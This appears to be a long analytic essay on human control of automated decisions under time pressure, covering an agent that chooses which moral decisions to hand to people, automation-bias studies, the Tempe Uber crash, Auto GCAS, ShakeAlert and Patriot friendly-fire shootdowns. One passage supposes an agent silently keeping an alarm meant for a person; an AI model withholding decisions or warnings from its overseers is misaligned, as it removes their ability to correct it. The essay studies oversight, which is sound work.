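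Participants' decisions showed no relation to the priorities they had stated, even when they worked alone, so the check against those priorities failed. Yet the agent in the shared and autonomous designs followed the stated priorities. It scored each patient from 1 to 3 for severity of symptoms, then added or subtracted up to 1 for fitness and the four social factors. A score of 3 or more meant intensive care, at least 2 but below 3 meant a ward bed, and anything lower meant home.

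In the paper's example, two patients with moderate symptoms and low fitness are scored for a participant who favours women, older people, married people and care workers. A single, 28-year-old male librarian scores 1.2 and goes home. A married, 62-year-old nurse scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed. Under the same rule, a severely ill patient who lost any fraction of a point for being single would go to the ward even if all three intensive care beds were empty.

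Few doctors would approve such a rule if they saw what it did. The procedure had no step in which participants tried the rule on past patients before it took effect, and such a trial is what makes an advance rule worth trusting. The autonomous design's poor results are therefore evidence against this rule and the way the researchers obtained it, but much weaker evidence against rules that people have tested.

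### An agent that chooses what to hand over

When people and an agent share decisions, someone has to decide which cases are difficult enough for a person. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), a simulated firefighting robot did this. The 72 participants, recruited from the university and personal contacts, each searched two burning buildings for victims, with up to 15 minutes per building. The robot scored the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6 and handed the decision to the participant if the score exceeded a threshold. There were two versions of the robot, which behaved alike except that one had a threshold of 3.5 and the other 5.0.

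The researchers built the scoring formulas from 54 people's ratings of firefighting scenarios. Suppose a critically injured victim is far from the source of the fire, the building is hotter than the safety threshold, and someone must decide whether to send firefighters in. The formula is then

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse.

With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47, so the agent with the lower threshold asks the person, while the more autonomous agent, which has the higher threshold, decides for itself. With 20 minutes left, the score is 5.47 and both ask. Because the score rises as time runs out, the more autonomous agent keeps this decision while a person would still have time to consider it. It hands the decision over only when about 29 minutes remain, which is just under three minutes of real time in the game.

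The less autonomous agent left people 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous one left them 19%. Only 53% of participants noticed the difference. Most of those who did preferred the agent that left them more decisions.

Participants could take back any decision the agent had kept. In the earlier ratings, people became uncomfortable with an agent deciding once the score passed about 4.2, so the researchers expected participants to take back decisions with scores from 4.2 to 5.0. On average, they took back only 27% of these. Some may have disagreed with the cutoff, which came from other people's average comfort. Participants took back more when the agent described the possible consequences of each option, but not when it showed how much each feature had contributed to the score.

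An agent that chooses which decisions to hand over holds part of the disputed power, because most people accept its allocation. A right to take decisions back protects people only if they use it. This agent at least announced each decision it kept. If it had silently kept an alarm meant for a person, it would have broken even the weaker rule.

But in this experiment most of that power belonged to the researchers. They had fixed the formula and the threshold, so anyone with the formula could work out beforehand which decisions the agent would keep. Raising the threshold by 1.5 points moved about half of all decisions from people to the machine. A fire service that made such a change would need approval from a named person who had seen those percentages. If a language model judged case by case what deserved a person's attention, the agent would hold the power, and nobody could work out beforehand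 which decisions it would keep.

Verhagen and colleagues also combined five measures into one score for meaningful human control: how much control participants felt they had, their awareness of the situation, their understanding of the agent, how appropriately they used their power to reassign decisions, and their sense of responsibility. The score was the lowest of the five, on the reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part.

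Participants scored an average of 51% with the less autonomous agent and 47% with the more autonomous one. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that the less autonomous agent handed over almost four times as many decisions. Poor understanding of the agent was the most common weak point, and giving people more decisions may add little control if they still don't understand it. The score may also be too crude to show the full difference, because it is the lowest of five imprecise measures, which pulls everyone's result down.

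### Wrong advice under time pressure

None of these studies shows how often hurried people accept bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). A person who relies on an AI appropriately can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their estimates overall and offset some of the harm done by time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice from the AI. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to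 11%.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's earlier estimate did, and its influence grew when time was short. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 clinicians on 12 borderline cases of injured children. The clinicians had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion in six cases and brain surgery in the other six. They heard a spoken report lasting about 91 seconds and had to answer within 30 seconds of its end. In some cases a display summarised the findings, and in others it also gave recommendations, of which nine were right and three wrong.

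Clinicians made more correct decisions with the recommendations than with no support, and took no longer. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions, but it also didn't do significantly worse than the summary with recommendations. The researchers set the recommendations' accuracy at 75%, so the experiment shows that clinicians can benefit from an imperfect adviser, but not how accurate a real one would be.

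When people receive advice may matter as much as how little time they have. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time moved away less from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues let people decide first, and those with less time were less willing to switch to the AI's recommendation. In both, time pressure seems to have made people stick more closely to whichever came first, the AI's prediction or their own decision. Showing the recommendation late protects a person's own judgement, but it also makes correct advice easier to ignore, as may have happened in Copenhagen. In a third experiment, by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when the advice came first, but none of the three experiments tested experts.

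Simulations suit such comparisons because researchers can plant errors, know the right answer and give every design the same kind of case. They are much weaker evidence about how people behave when a life depends on the answer. Higher stakes may change how people respond to advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice, although the difference wasn't significant. Urgency is also hard to reproduce. Van der Waa's professionals described extreme time pressure, while the laypeople in the later hospital simulation said they hadn't felt much.

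The experiments are also too short to show how months of routine use affect people. Users have less reason to stay suspicious of an adviser that is wrong once in a hundred cases than of one that is wrong a quarter of the time, so automation bias could be worse with a more accurate system.

### Control or only a signature

A record of approvals can't show whether a reviewer exercised control. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. A reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, for 885 approvals in all. She stops 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations. Someone who approved 885 at random would leave the same number of approvals in the log but stop only about 6 of the wrong ones.

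The reviewer also stops 95 recommendations that were right. Her review is worth having only if letting a wrong recommendation through does more than 4.75 times (95/20) as much harm as stopping a right one. That may well be true when the wrong recommendation is to send a sick patient home, but it may not be when it is to send an ambulance.

A few seconds can be enough for a real decision if the person has been following the case and already has a view. The trauma clinicians had listened to the whole report before a recommendation appeared, so they could compare it with their own judgment. Someone who sees the case and the recommendation together and has five seconds to respond can catch an obvious absurdity, but her approval doesn't mean she has checked for anything subtler. Requiring her to approve every case doesn't help, because it leaves even less time for each.

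An organisation can test whether its staff or the agent is making the decisions by planting wrong recommendations in drills run at the normal pace of work, then comparing how often staff reject wrong recommendations and right ones. If the rates are the same, the agent is making the decisions, and the people who chose to let it do so are responsible.

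## Cars, aircraft and earthquake warnings, where no person can respond in time

Some dangers unfold too quickly for a person to react. People can then control the outcome only through what they decided beforehand, including how much they let a machine do without human approval.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving at about 44 mph, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's own records:

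| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
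| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. A one-second pause began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ended. It sounded a warning and planned to slow gradually |

The driver began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. These faults used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds.

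The pause used up most of the remaining time. Whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard or very sudden braking, the software held off braking while it checked the danger and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That was a reasonable worry. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though hard braking may not have caused any of these.

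But the car also gave the driver no alert when the pause began. Uber expected her to notice the danger herself and take over during that second. A false alert wouldn't have caused a rear-end crash, so the reason for delaying the brakes didn't apply to the alert, though frequent false alerts might have caused alarm fatigue.

Removing the pause would not have been enough. Uber had limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. The recorded speeds imply that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within those limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the quicker build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 23 mph, which is far easier to survive. The software was also designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent a collision, and to slow gently otherwise.

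The Volvo that Uber had converted had its own collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 160 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop, so the driver would have had roughly 1.4 seconds to start braking hard, which an alert driver might just have managed. The automatic brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

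### The driver, the company and the blame

The warning came too late for anyone to respond. But an attentive driver wouldn't have needed it, since the NTSB estimates that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and react. The actual driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. Tempe is therefore only partly a case of people being too slow, because a person had time to act at first but no longer did by the time the software detected an emergency.

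The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal fault, said the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, the state's insufficient oversight, and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

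She had the authority and the ability to stop the car, so holding her partly responsible is fair. But Uber had months to foresee that someone in her position would stop watching. People monitor automation badly, and they get worse as the automation fails less often. She had already completed that route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras on its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year.

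When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the pause, and the software braked even when it could only make a crash less severe. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Volvo's automatic braking system stayed active, each car carried two people, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

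Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in December 2020. By then Waymo was carrying passengers near Phoenix in cars with no driver to take over. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2024 it adopted a rule requiring new cars to have automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians, with an original deadline of September 2029.

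### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies a fighter jet away from the ground when the pilot is about to crash. Pilots crash sound aircraft because they lose track of which way is up, or because a hard turn drains blood from the brain and they pass out. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). His F-16 fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the student couldn't hear. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself.

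*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that earlier systems relied mainly on warnings, which did too little to prevent ground collisions. The warnings were prone to false alarms and didn't help a pilot who was unconscious, disoriented or about to make the wrong manoeuvre. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) argues that reducing the accident rate substantially further would require a system that takes control of the aircraft.

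The designers ranked three requirements. The system must do no harm, must not interfere with the pilot's mission, and must prevent collisions, in that order. They were therefore willing to let it miss some crashes if preventing them would have meant interrupting pilots who were in no danger. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, sets out how it decides when to act:

1. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it began an escape now, allowing for a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
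2. It scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and takes the highest point at each distance.
3. It compares the escape path with that profile, allowing for errors in the map and in the jet's position.
4. It orders the escape at the last moment when the jet can still clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

Choosing that moment was the hardest part. Let T be the time left until even the best escape would fail. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort, which showed the researchers how small T had to be before pilots no longer considered an automatic escape a nuisance. If that value is N, the system should act when

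0 < T ≤ N.

A system that automatically steers a jet away from the ground must act early enough to prevent a crash, but not so early that it annoys pilots, who may switch it off. Lyons and colleagues call the interval between these limits the "nuisance budget". They measure it in time because height alone is a poor measure of danger. A height of 1,000 feet is plenty in level flight but may be far too little in a steep dive.

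The pilot can override the system, but only in some ways. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Skoog on an early test programme that at first let pilots override everything. A wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds could make the jet lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore blocked pilots from rolling or turning the jet during an escape, but let them pull up harder or cancel the escape with a switch on the control stick. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as an escape approaches, so a conscious pilot can avoid it by pulling up first.

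Testing ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic escapes without a failure, according to Shapiro. The system entered service in September 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The counts probably differ because they were made at different times. Some of these pilots might have recovered unaided, though it is hard to believe the unconscious student would have.

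The totals leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and escape maneuvers that pilots didn't need. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively and rely on it to save them. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, still consider false alarms a neglected research problem. The technology has been slower to reach airliners. Aviation Today (2018) reported that a test pilot expected airliners to get such a system before long, but that Boeing and Airbus had no plans for one.

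Auto GCAS and Uber's software both delayed acting to avoid false alarms. But Auto GCAS calculates how long it can safely wait, whereas Uber's software waited one second with only 1.2 seconds left. Auto GCAS also needs no action from the pilot when the wait ends, while Uber's software relied on the driver in emergencies too severe for it to handle.

### Earthquake warnings that nobody approves

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which warns people in California, Oregon and Washington that shaking is on its way. It detects earthquakes that have already begun, rather than predicting them, and tries to get alerts to phones before the damaging waves arrive. Its network has nearly 1,700 stations, according to a news article posted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, and also uses data from nearby states.

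Software estimates the earthquake's magnitude and the shaking expected in each area, and sends alerts if both estimates pass fixed thresholds. Emergency messages to every phone in an area normally require a magnitude of at least 5.0 and expected shaking of at least intensity IV, which is strong enough to rattle windows and dishes. The MyShake app uses lower thresholds, magnitude 4.5 and intensity III. ShakeAlert also withholds warnings for smaller earthquakes, but it does so under a public rule set in advance.

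The first waves from an earthquake travel at roughly 6 km a second and usually do little damage. The stronger waves follow at about 3.5 km a second. Suppose enough stations detect the first waves, and the alert reaches phones, within 8 seconds of the start. The warning people get then depends on their distance, and on whether someone has to check the alert first:

| Distance from the earthquake | Strong waves arrive after | Warning with no human check | Warning after a 20-second check |
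|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 seconds | None | None |
| 60 km | 17 seconds | 9 seconds | None |
| 290 km | 83 seconds | 75 seconds | 55 seconds |

At 60 km, nine seconds is enough to get under a table, and any useful human check would use all of it.

On 4 December 2025, at 8:06 a.m., ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles (290 km) away, received phone alerts to drop, cover and hold on, according to a Reuters report in Aletihad. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told the broadcaster KQED that it was the first "through and through false alert delivery", although the system had sometimes alerted more people than it should have.

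USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software interpreted false readings from five stations as one earthquake. Three came from a single communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, one from a broken seismometer, and one from local noise in a built-up area. Because three of the readings shared a cause, the agreement between stations was weaker evidence of an earthquake than it looked. Safeguards meant to catch such signals also failed.

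People withdrew the alert afterwards, but accounts conflict on how long this took. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada were a false alarm*, says several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says roughly an hour. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress asked USGS about the false alert and how it decides whether to send alerts.

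The false alert doesn't show that a person should approve every warning, since a check would have made a real warning useless near Carson City. But there was much less need to alert the Bay Area at once, because strong waves from Carson City would have taken more than a minute to arrive. Software could alert people nearby immediately and wait to alert distant cities until stations in between had also detected the waves. In December 2025 those stations would have detected nothing. This proposal is an inference from the travel times, and USGS would have to test whether the rule delayed warnings of very large earthquakes, which can spread along a fault for a minute or more.

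### When lack of time justifies acting alone

If getting permission takes longer than the time available, requiring it amounts to forbidding the action, so people may reasonably decide beforehand to let the machine act without asking. They still have to weigh the consequences of a mistake. An unnecessary escape manoeuvre interrupts a flight for a few seconds, and a false earthquake alert sends people under tables and reduces their trust in the system. Unnecessary hard braking on a busy road can injure someone. Automatic missile defences rely on the same argument, although their mistakes can kill people.

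The argument doesn't justify withholding a warning, because a machine can warn a person and act at the same time, without waiting for an answer. Uber's software could have sounded its alert at the start of the one-second pause and kept checking during it. This would hardly have helped in Tempe, because the driver looked up at about that moment anyway. The crash is therefore weak evidence for the benefit of an earlier warning, though it does illustrate the flaw in the reasoning.

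A warning can be useful even when a machine estimates that nobody has time to respond, because the estimate may be wrong, as it would be for a driver who was already reaching for the brake. A warning can also startle people into doing the wrong thing, and that danger is real, since test pilots lost hundreds of feet through 0.3-second inputs. The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with it by limiting what the pilot could do during an escape, and they kept the arrows that showed an escape was coming.

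When several warnings are due within the same few seconds, the lack of time can justify holding one back. If an airliner is about to hit the ground, its ground warning takes priority over instructions for avoiding another aircraft, because a crew that hears both may not have time to follow either. Engineers set this order in advance, and the crew still hears about the more immediate danger.

Designers more often hold a warning back to avoid false alarms, which can be a good reason. But as with the short delays on hospital alarms, the delay is justified only if the person can still act when it ends. Designers could shorten the delay as the danger gets closer, and drop it once the person would need every remaining second.

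## Air defence and military decision support

Missile defences also have to act within seconds or minutes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries killed three aircrew when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, although people had the power to stop the missile in both cases.

### What the Patriot crews saw

Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space, while Patriot works in crowded lower airspace, where it can more easily misclassify a friendly aircraft as a threat.

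The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes how a battery in Kuwait came to fire on the Tornado in the early hours of 23 March:

1. The Tornado began descending towards its base. Its flight path now matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world.
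2. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the pilots. Many coalition aircraft also answered a simpler query, but the battery didn't have the codes for it.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

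The software already treated the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile, so the failed query was not independent of the symbol and gave the crew less evidence than it seemed to.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the jet when its path changed. But the army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system, and a crew that waited too long to fire at a real missile could die. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

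The crew also had little information from outside the battery. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, not that the software fired by itself. It concluded that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

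After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, a battalion's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

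The standby order left the final decision to a person, but the officer made it without realising. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers a reprimand unwarranted because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

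The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well in its main role, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reports that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

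The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about 1 in 20,000 of them. Yet 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The error rate per encounter is unknown, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. But when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, even if a classifier is very accurate, a worrying share of its alarms can be false.

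The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and called for more operator control. Operators would need different training to exercise that control. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills crews needed to keep track of aircraft.

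People made similar mistakes without Patriot's software. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. Hawley wants crews to question the software more, but accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

Neither the strict rule nor the weaker rule would have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the software raised false alarms and withheld nothing. But both rules would let an agent add reasons for doubt to an alarm. According to the timeline in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), Patriot detected the Tornado when it returned to Kuwaiti airspace, but classified it as a missile only after it began to descend towards the airbase. If an agent had noted this beside the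 symbol, the crew might have waited, though they would have had to read and believe the note within a minute.

### How policy treats urgency

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every use of force, as Michael Santoro, a professor of management, notes in an article for the Modern War Institute.

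The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed base or vehicle against attacks that are time-critical or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided that the systems target only objects, not people. Exempt systems still need testing and legal review.

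A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption. The exemption's conditions would not have saved the F/A-18, since people were supervising and the software was aiming at what it had classified as a missile. The directive also requires clear feedback on what a system is doing and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off, which is more relevant here. A control that made the system fire when set to "ready" would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

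Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, write that anyone who controls a system by setting its limits beforehand must also plan for likely legal and moral problems. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder was one such problem. The coalition had a procedure for it, but it depended on the pilots knowing that the transponder had failed.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mainly under a convention on conventional weapons that makes decisions by consensus. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. There is still no treaty, and one country's objection is enough to stop the conference from opening negotiations on one. The main positions are:

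- More than 120 countries support a binding treaty. Many would ban weapons that people can't adequately control and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants limits on how long, where and on what scale such weapons operate, with people able to intervene in time.
- The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a treaty, generally arguing that existing law is sufficient or that negotiations would be premature. In November 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution encouraging progress towards negotiations, which 156 countries supported.
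- China has supported a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons, which includes those that nobody can stop once they are active.
- Britain opposes weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", in the words of a policy that Boardman and McNeish quote. It prefers to develop norms for applying existing law.

The Red Cross's limits would probably allow a supervised missile defence that targets only objects. It is harder to say what counts as timely intervention when the crew has one minute to act.

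### When time is short by nature or by choice

A system that only recommends can also displace human judgement. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that meaningful human control should extend to software that advises military commanders. People should be able to check the software's interpretation, assess its recommendations and foresee the consequences of acting on them.

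Amoroso and colleagues distinguish situations where time is inherently scarce from those where organisations make it scarce. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection would give leaders more time to think, but someone also needs time to check whether the AI is right. Even software that performs very well in tests may make a rare error that no person would make, for reasons nobody can quickly reconstruct.

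If AI detects a launch 3 minutes sooner but officers need 5 extra minutes to rule out a software error, leaders have 2 minutes less to decide. This loss isn't inevitable, since officers already have to check warnings from existing systems. If the AI ran alongside those systems as a second opinion, it could help without adding a step that everyone has to wait for.

The 30-minute limit is also partly a choice, because it matters most to a country that plans to launch before incoming missiles land. A country whose submarines would survive the attack could wait for proof and still retaliate, although its leaders might fear losing their ability to give orders. Governments can therefore give decision-makers more time by changing their plans as well as by buying faster software.

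Amoroso and colleagues illustrate scarcity by choice with allegations about Israeli targeting in Gaza. The claim that officers approved targets in about 20 seconds comes from an anonymous source in an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, and used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was male. The article also reported that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. If these claims are true, the check might have caught a woman marked by mistake but would have missed a man with no connection to any armed group.

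The Israeli military denied the central claim in a statement published by the Guardian that month. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and military directives. Neither side has published records of review times that outsiders could check, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation.

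An earlier +972 article, from 2023, described a different system that recommended about 100 targets a day, where people had once produced 50 a year. A source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Reviewing 100 targets at 20 seconds each would take one person 33 minutes. At 20 minutes each, it would take 33 hours of work, which five people could do in one eight-hour shift. If such a unit had only seconds for each target, the cause would be its staffing and the number of targets its commanders demanded. Some targets may be urgent because they are about to move or attack, which is a reason to review them first but not to rush the rest.

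Amoroso and colleagues recommend displays that slow people down before grave decisions, clear responsibility at each level of command, and training in scepticism. Slowing people down suits cases where commanders created the time pressure themselves, but it would have been dangerous for a Patriot crew facing a real missile. Training can help in both cases, but experiments with experts under time pressure suggest that some will still abandon a correct judgement when a machine gives wrong advice.

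### Control in design or at the moment of use

Santoro takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable when stakes are high and time is short. His example is a white van that might carry attackers or civilians. Soldiers may fail to stop an attack or may kill innocent people, and reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Santoro wants commanders to set the balance between these risks beforehand, through system design and rules of engagement. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was malfunctioning instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

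Santoro answers the objection that war is too unpredictable for AI models by arguing that a frightened person may also fail in a situation too new for a well-trained model. One incident gives his argument some support. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking aircraft. They had about four minutes between its appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

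Design also contributed to that mistake. Ding writes that an engineer had argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, the crew had to work this out by comparing altitude readings during a fight.

The Patriot shootings support much of Santoro's argument. Ding reports that testing had already shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The transponder queries had also performed poorly in exercises, and Hawley had warned about the dangers of automatic operation in 1992. The people responsible had years to deal with these problems before the one-minute engagement that killed the Tornado's crew.

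But that history also shows how design can fail as a means of control. Ding blames a development process in which users gave feedback only when the system was almost finished and hard to change. Shifting responsibility to designers and buyers protects people only if someone has the power to delay a system until its known faults are fixed.

Testing also has limits. By the rule of three, showing that Patriot would wrongly fire on fewer than 1 in 20,000 friendly flights would take about 60,000 error-free test flights, more than the coalition flew in the war. Simulations could supply many of those flights, but only if their designers thought to include faulty transponders and ghost tracks.

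Santoro argues against individual overrides on the assumption that the operator has no more information than the system. That was nearly true of the crew that shot down the Tornado, but only because they lacked a proper link to headquarters. With one, the crew might have learned that a friendly aircraft was returning to base. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The satellite system could not take that into account. An override is worth keeping when the person has separate evidence and enough time to use it.

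Monitoring for systematic failure might have helped before anyone died. Patriot radars had locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, and commanders could have counted those locks as warnings. After the Tornado was lost, they responded with the standby order, but it left the automatic mode on and the ghost tracks unexplained. Monitoring only for another aircraft misclassified as an anti-radiation missile would have missed the fault that killed the F/A-18's pilot.

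Commanders also have time between a system's design and its firing to adapt it to a particular war. The British inquiry wanted Patriot's criteria narrowed to the missiles Iraq was known to have, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Commanders could have ordered both before the first flight, and a crew could have followed those rules without having to judge in one minute whether the software was right.

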